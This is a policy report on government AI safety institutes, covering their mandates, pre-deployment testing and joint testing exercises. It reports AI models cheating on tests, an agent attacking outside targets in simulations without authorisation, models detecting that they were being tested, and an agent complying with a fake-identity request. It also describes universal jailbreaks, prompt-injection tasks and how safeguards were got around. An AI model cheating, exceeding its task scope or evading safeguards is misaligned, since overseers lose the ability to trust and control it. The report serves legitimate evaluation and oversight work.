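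Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northgate, the hypothetical company from the first section, had a turnover of €10 billion and refused the office access to its model, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million. The UK institute could respond to the same refusal only by asking again or complaining publicly.

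The smaller members mostly do different work. France's INESIA brings together existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Canada's institute puts much of its effort into funding research. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed research as the Singaporean centre's only activity, and evaluations and standards as Japan's. A country without the staff to examine each new frontier model before release can still contribute to the Network, for instance by working out how to test a model in several languages.

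### Where an early description no longer fits

Araujo and colleagues sorted the work of the first institutes into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research included testing models, improving testing methods and building up the field. Standards work meant using guidelines and protocols to influence how companies and governments behave. Cooperation meant connecting governments, industry and researchers at home and abroad. Evaluations were part of all three, since an institute might develop a test, recommend it as standard practice and then run it jointly with another country.

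The scheme still describes the UK institute well. It is less useful for comparing it with the EU AI Office, because "standards" covers both guidelines that companies may ignore and rules backed by fines. Araujo and colleagues did say that the EU office had a much broader and stronger mandate, but they wrote almost two years before the office could fine a model provider.

CAISI has moved even further from the description. Araujo and colleagues counted it among three "first-wave" institutes, which shared a clear focus on safety. Its work now includes tracking competition with China and resisting foreign regulation, neither of which fits comfortably under "cooperation". Araujo and colleagues had expected that a second wave of institutes, perhaps starting with France, might put more weight on innovation. The United States, though part of the first wave, has since made that change.

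### Did the work change with the names?

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated the reasons for the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

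The government interpreted "security" to include the risk that an AI system might itself escape human control, as well as threats from criminals and hostile states. In a written statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), it cited Bengio's scientific report on risks from "the models themselves" and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

The institute's later publications support Kyle's claim of continuity fairly well. In October 2026 its website still listed among its research areas alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it does not). The institute has also published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which is not a security subject in the narrow sense. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on "cheating",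 where a model does something outside its task or against the rules. The main additions were work on crime and closer ties to defence. Bias had never been central to the Bletchley agenda.

Published research cannot settle every worry about the change, because defence work is often secret. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI in its military and security services. It argued that this would itself create security risks, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

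The US government gave a more political reason for renaming its institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks the institute was given with its new name, including voluntary standards, tests for national security risks and assessments of foreign AI. President Trump had already revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, under which the institute began.

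CAISI's priorities did change. In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for it: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). CAISI's recent assessments include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies. It has also agreed to help a federal purchasing agency evaluate AI systems before the government buys them.

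Much of the technical work continued, however. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models, a review of how to monitor AI systems after release, and joint work with the UK institute. CAISI's research blog covers models that cheat in tests, a problem that also concerns British researchers. The choice of models and the purpose of the work therefore changed more than the methods did. The publishing ban makes the agenda difficult to follow after June 2026, but CAISI still published some work. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared no earlier than mid-June, when the model came out, and by mid-November it had also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation.

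The American office, CAISI, changed its name again in autumn 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This time the office's list of duties stayed almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term is confusing because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses humans at every mental task.

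### Adviser or regulator?

People who want institutes to remain technical advisers argue that companies will show more to a partner than to a regulator. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that close collaboration with developers let the two sides share information and reduce risks. In the same answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he credited the institute's tests with finding many vulnerabilities. Good testing also needs help that is hard to specify in a law, such as an engineer explaining how a filter works, and a company that expects a fine for every flaw has a reason to have its lawyers deal with the institute instead.

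The British government faces a further difficulty because the country is not home to any major AI developer. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to force an American company to hand over a model before releasing it anywhere, when testing is most useful.

The argument for legal powers also starts from the institutes' dependence on companies. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model may hesitate to criticise the current one. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the institutes' closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. Voluntary access can also stop at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption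 at 17 days. After access resumed, Narayan conceded in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

That episode is weaker evidence for a British law than it first appears, because the US government had intervened and the companies had not withdrawn their goodwill. If British law had required them to share models, they would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments and might well have followed Washington's.

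British ministers have not committed themselves. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Some members of Parliament want to go much further. In September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and monitor the resources needed to build it, according to Mondaq. It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support.

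Congress could impose duties directly on the leading developers, most of which are based in the United States, but its most advanced proposal for CAISI does not. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the office into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, although Obernolte told a hearing in July that the office needed closer to $100 million. It would keep CAISI as an adviser but make it harder for a future administration to abolish.

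Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with a safety body's findings.

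These proposals address independence from companies and independence from government, which the debate often confuses. Powers to demand access would make an institute less dependent on companies, but they would not have protected CAISI from losing its director or its freedom to publish, because the government made those decisions. A law giving the director a fixed term and requiring the office to publish its findings would help with that problem, even if CAISI still could not fine anyone.

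Others would rather change what the institutes do than give them powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute help build a private industry of AI testers, set requirements for testing systems in critical infrastructure, and do more research on verification. The institute could build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other institutes already use. In a July 2026 article, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued for a network of institutes that share methods and incident reports and also deal with privacy, data and accountability. Under either plan, the institutes would be useful even when companies withhold their newest models, but no one would gain the power to stop a dangerous release, and a wider remit would spread an institute's technical staff more thinly.

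The EU AI Office is the main test of whether one body can both evaluate AI models and enforce the rules on them. It has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies will become more guarded with its evaluators than with Britain's.

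## Does government testing change what AI companies release?

Government testers have found weaknesses in AI safeguards that the companies then fixed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such fixes in some detail. But there is no public evidence that a test by the UK institute or CAISI has delayed or stopped the release of a frontier model. The US government held back several models in 2026, though apparently not because of CAISI's tests.

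UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes two roles for outside testers. They can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest, and they can help the company improve its safeguards. Testers depend on the company's goodwill to help with safeguards, and that dependence can make it harder to check the company's claims.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

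Testing begins with a voluntary agreement between an institute and a company. The British institute, UK AISI, had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to a progress report on its blog. The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, later that year. Its parent agency, NIST, said the institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. By May 2026 the American institute, now called CAISI, had also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

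The company then decides what the testers may use. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical company from the first section, offers only its finished product, and the model refuses to answer questions about a dangerous virus. The testers cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer. Companies have therefore also supplied "helpful-only" versions with safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could start with the easiest target and work up to harder ones.

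OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists some unusual help that the company gave the UK institute. The testers received unreleased prototypes of safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This help let the testers work faster, but real attackers have none of it, so some of the flaws the testers found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover.

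Evaluators often have little time to test a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, the private evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence about the model, because the testing period was so short and the model often suspected that it was being tested.

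The testers also have to get the model to perform at its best. They may ask it questions with known answers, have a scientist probe it, or run it as an agent with a task and software tools. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested a version of OpenAI's o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

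Newer models are harder to evaluate. UK AISI found in 2026 that agents could solve more difficult tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can underestimate them. Every model in the institute's cyber tests also tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. A high score may therefore be partly due to cheating, so evaluators need to check how a model reached its answer.

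Finally, the institute reports to the company, which decides what to do. The public learns the results later, if at all. The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release on 5 December 2024 but did not publish them until 18 December, and the British institute kept its biology findings private. Outsiders therefore could not comment before OpenAI decided to release the model, and they still cannot compare all the findings with OpenAI's response.

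### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes published the results of two joint tests in late 2024, the first on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's capabilities and safeguards, and published their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found "significant shortcomings" in the results on biology and safeguards. There is no public evidence that the test changed the model's safeguards or its release.

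The institutes compared o1's scores with those of four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows the institutes' main published results.

| Tester and task | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving the quality or speed of AI models | 48% | 49% |
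| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results in cybersecurity. The American institute used only public challenges, while the British institute had developed 32 of its 47 challenges privately. The numbers were also small, since the American gap of ten percentage points amounts to four challenges. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the earlier models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others had. The American institute also found o1 generally comparable in biology, although it did better with specialist software.

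Comparing models this way helps show whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available, but not whether the available models are safe. The institutes called their findings preliminary and did not publish a score above which they would have considered o1 too dangerous to release. The published results gave OpenAI little reason to delay the model or add safeguards, and there is no sign that they led it to do either.

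### Repairs in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that the UK institute and CAISI had found in their systems. These accounts are the best public evidence that government testing has changed AI products.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and other software for a person. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it later found a way past them, and its attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of being told. CAISI had received early access to the product but attacked the version already on sale, so the finding improved a safeguard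 but could not have influenced the launch.

The UK institute worked with OpenAI on a different problem, safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

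The British testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of the classifiers that screen conversations. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material get past them. Towards the end of the testing, the testers needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

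Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, while preparing models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic fixed some individually, but it restructured the safeguard in response to one universal jailbreak, because a simple patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. This is the most substantial change that either company attributes to government testers.

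Both companies name specific flaws and the repairs that followed. OpenAI's own checks had apparently missed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The UK institute's effect on the biological safeguards is harder to judge, because OpenAI had also arranged more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, which might have found some of the same problems.

However, the companies wrote both accounts, and they benefit from appearing responsible and cooperative. Official statements add little independent confirmation. NIST cites the companies' posts as describing security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mainly directs readers to the same posts. OpenAI does report that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work.

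The British government has published one measurement that fits the companies' accounts. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time British testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute may have contributed to the increase, but companies also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards.

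### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Tests in 2026 produced more worrying results. In April, the UK institute published its cyber evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The institute's next major cyber test was of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute also simulated a 32-step break-in to a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, making it the second model to do so.

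In May, the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend. In December, it had estimated the doubling time for some cyber tasks at about eight months.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos through its own partner programme, Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. There is no public evidence that the British results led to this restriction or to any new safeguard. The results may have been more useful to people who defend computer networks. At about the same time, the institute shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced AI.

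Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the UK institute tested whether the model would respect the limits of its task. The institute designed this new test after other models attacked the supply chains of real open-source software. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The testers gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside Astra, so it could not reach a real system.

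Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In a separate test, the institute found no cases of the model sabotaging AI safety research.

These results are hard to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, it is less dangerous than it appeared in the tests. But the institute pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated during real security incidents. The institute was running further experiments to find out how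 much this belief influenced Astra.

OpenAI released Astra on the same day as its system card, which included the British institute's findings and described Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both can be true because they come from different tests, but the institute's result was an independent check on a claim that OpenAI had made prominently. The comparison would have been more useful to outsiders if it had appeared before the launch.

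There is no evidence that the British test changed Astra's release date. OpenAI did add much stronger safeguards for the model, including encryption and constant monitoring, but it attributed them to a July security incident involving its own agents and to Astra's cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra* also says the company's own investigation established that the model met its "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

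The institute's work may have influenced one smaller decision. Its tests suggested that Astra could complete far longer tasks than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which makes a model harder to monitor. OpenAI said it had no current plans to offer a version that works this way, but did not say whether the institute's result was a reason.

### When Washington held models back

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, and concern about a possible jailbreak. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the White House lifted the restrictions after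 Anthropic agreed to guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities.

The government therefore changed both a model's availability and its safeguards, but it is much less clear that government testing led to these changes. Public accounts do not establish who found the possible jailbreak, and CAISI apparently had little say in the decision.

The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). OpenAI cooperated but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*). According to The Next Web, a White House official denied that the government approves releases and described companies' participation as voluntary. But after what had happened to Anthropic, a company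 would have had good reason to agree.

President Trump had set up a formal process with an executive order on 2 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes it as a request that companies voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. The administration had reportedly shortened the period, originally 90 days, after lobbying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, emphasises that the US government would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and therefore before British testers.

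### The British institute loses its place

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the developers are American companies.

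A model that can find unknown flaws in software could expose a government's own systems, so it makes some sense to repair those systems before more people can use the model. But sharing a model with a close ally's testing institute is much less risky than releasing it to the public. The policy also had not always kept British testers out before a launch. They tested Astra before its release, though the Americans may have finished their own review first.

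The delay could still make a British test much less useful. If Northgate finished a model on 1 March and planned to launch it on 10 April, a 30-day American review would leave ten days for the UK institute to find any weaknesses and for Northgate to fix them.

Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) dates the model to the beginning of September. Anthropic said it was available only to a group of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested Astra.

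A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government played down the problem, saying that the institute was still working closely with the United States and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety.

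Ministers lobbied privately for access. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the lobbying to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models".

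The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave for the interruption match the time between the two newspaper reports, from 24 September to 11 October. They do not measure how long British testers went without a particular model. The institute had missed Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared, and it is unclear whether the institute ever received that model. According to The Indian Express, the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

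As far as public accounts show, no American law prevented Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5.1, and the company apparently refrained because the White House asked it to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

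An embedded evaluator could follow a model during training, and so might find problems while there is more time to fix them. The UK institute already does some work of this kind. In July it published early lessons from attacking the internal systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models.

It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. The arrangement's value will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether anyone has to act on their objections before a launch. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's permission to publish could help the company repair its safeguards, but would not give the public an independent check on its claims.

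## What has the network of institutes produced?

In its first two years, the Network ran three joint testing exercises, agreed on a list of testing principles and wrote a guide for evaluators. All of this work is about how to test AI models. The members have not published a joint judgement on the safety of any frontier model.

### The launch in San Francisco

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes set four priorities in the mission statement for its launch in November 2024. Members planned to share research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common best practices for testing, find shared ways to interpret test results, and help countries at all levels of development take part. Each priority includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share a result or join an exercise.

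Australia and Canada also led joint research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. But most of the Network's published joint work concerns testing, starting with three exercises in its first eight months.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
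|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Tests | School maths, reading, ability in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking tasks | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, 119 hacking tasks |

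### One model, three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in the weeks before the launch. They chose Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Each institute tested it on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models, but the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

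International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

| Institute | School maths (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes had tried to run the maths test in the same way. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The three teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how long the model's answers could be and how the software picked out the final answer.

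Because of such details, scoring software can mark an answer wrong even when the model solved the problem. For example, a model may correctly work out that a shop sold 24 apples but reach the length limit before it writes "24", or it may write "24 apples" when the software accepts only a number. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, or 63 more correct answers per thousand, with no change to the model.

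The reading test results differed for another reason, which was that the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason before answering and spent extra time improving their instructions. The model's F1 score was more than nine points higher with the American prompts than with the British ones.

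An F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model included. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model with 90% precision and 70% recall scores about 79%.

Neither team had made a mistake. The American score is a better estimate of what the model can do with good instructions, and the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. But the choice of method could matter a great deal if a government used scores to make decisions, for example by requiring stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. With a gap like the one in the reading test, the same model would need the safeguards under the American method but not under the British one. The thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would mean little without an agreed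 way to run the test.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The testers had written their reasoning examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests.

### Do safeguards work in every language?

In the next exercise, members tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They translated questions from three existing benchmarks, producing 6,000 new prompts. The exercise covered ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran them on Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

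Evaluators often use another AI model to grade answers because reading thousands of them takes people a long time. The Network used such an AI judge and then had people with expertise in each language check its grades. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, with some exceptions in areas such as privacy. But human reviewers disagreed with the grades in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An evaluator who relied on the AI judge alone could therefore have overlooked real differences in how the safeguards worked.

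The human grades had weaknesses too. Reviewers interpreted some answers differently despite detailed instructions, and few people checked the grades in some languages. Members also reported results from a single run in each language, although they had first done several runs in English, Japanese and Chinese to check whether the overall results were stable.

The United Kingdom led a cybersecurity part of the exercise, using Mistral Large. Its testers ran 40 hacking tasks from a public benchmark called Cybench in English and Korean, and a larger set of questions that France had developed. The figure of over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts in the Network's summary counts 13,000 prompts that the testers ran ten times each. Members had agreed on their prompts and software before starting, which saved them much of the work they had needed to do after the pilot to reconcile results.

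The members stressed that their results did not show whether either model was unsafe or suitable for release. The full report on the language tests appeared in June 2025.

### Testing models that act

In July 2025, the Network published an exercise on AI agents to accompany its meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). It was the largest so far, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

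In Singapore's part of the exercise, agents could use simulated tools, for example to read a file or send money. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to somebody else. The agent was supposed to ignore that instruction and finish the job. A third group of harmless tasks contained a trap, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of them included a password.

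The larger model, a closed one that only its developer can distribute, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. The best results in the earlier language exercise, where models only answered questions, were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safeguards which work in conversation may not work as well when a model can act.

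These pass rates do not mean that the larger model caused harm in 54% of tasks, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not use its tools properly. In English, the agent failed around 30% of the harmless tasks because it could not carry them out. A single pass rate therefore does not distinguish dangerous agents from clumsy or overcautious ones. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting each type of situation separately.

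The choice of judge also mattered. Human reviewers and two AI judges marked the agents' work. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 23% and 28% of cases on average, usually because they were too lenient, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In one case, the AI judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for starting, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

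For example, if human reviewers passed 72 of the 156 tasks (46%), an AI judge that disagreed with them in 23% of cases would mark about 36 tasks differently. If all its mistakes were lenient, it would pass 108 tasks (69%). Real judges make mistakes in both directions, so the gap would normally be smaller. In Mandarin Chinese, both AI judges were stricter than the human reviewers. The Network concluded that AI judges could give a rough indication but could not yet reliably replace people in judging agents.

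The sample was too small for fine comparisons, since two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Software tools could also stop working if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. Some agents noticed that their surroundings were artificial. One followed an instruction to create a false identity and apply for a US Social Security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

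### Which settings matter?

For the cybersecurity part, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on hacking challenges. They agreed on a standard set-up with ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

In tests after the pilot, changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference to the score. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, because both models succeeded much less often on the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench than on the 79 tasks in another benchmark, Intercode. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced the success of one model but not the other. Increasing the number of attempts from five to ten did little to make the results more certain.

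The testers also doubled the number of tokens (words or parts of words) an agent could process while working on a task. With 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, one model solved almost no additional Cybench tasks, even though it had used up the smaller allowance in about 81% of the tasks it failed. It had been spending its tokens on approaches that did not work.

This result may not apply to newer models, which make better use of extra computing power. The testers' general advice is more likely to last. They recommend first trying a comparable model on the test to find the point where a larger allowance stops helping, then setting the limit above that point.

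They also recommend checking that every task can be solved. The models encountered faults in the simulated computers in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These faults may have made the models look weaker than they were, although a more capable agent might have found a way round them.

### What part did the United States play?

The report on the agent exercise names nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names the same nine for the language exercise. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is missing from both lists. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, but that figure may be the number of members in the Network.

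The United States did contribute to both exercises. The February 2025 summary of the language exercise credits it with input and analysis in the cybersecurity part. In the agent exercise, the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench and the agents CAISI had built for it. The public evidence suggests that American staff did not run the tests in either exercise. None of these documents explains why the United States is not on the lists.

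The United States remained in the Network despite the absence. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and its parent agency's draft guidance became an important source for the guide the members published the following summer.

### A new name and a coordinator

When the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name in December 2025, the UK government said the new focus on measurement and evaluation reflected the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. As coordinator, the United Kingdom led work to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

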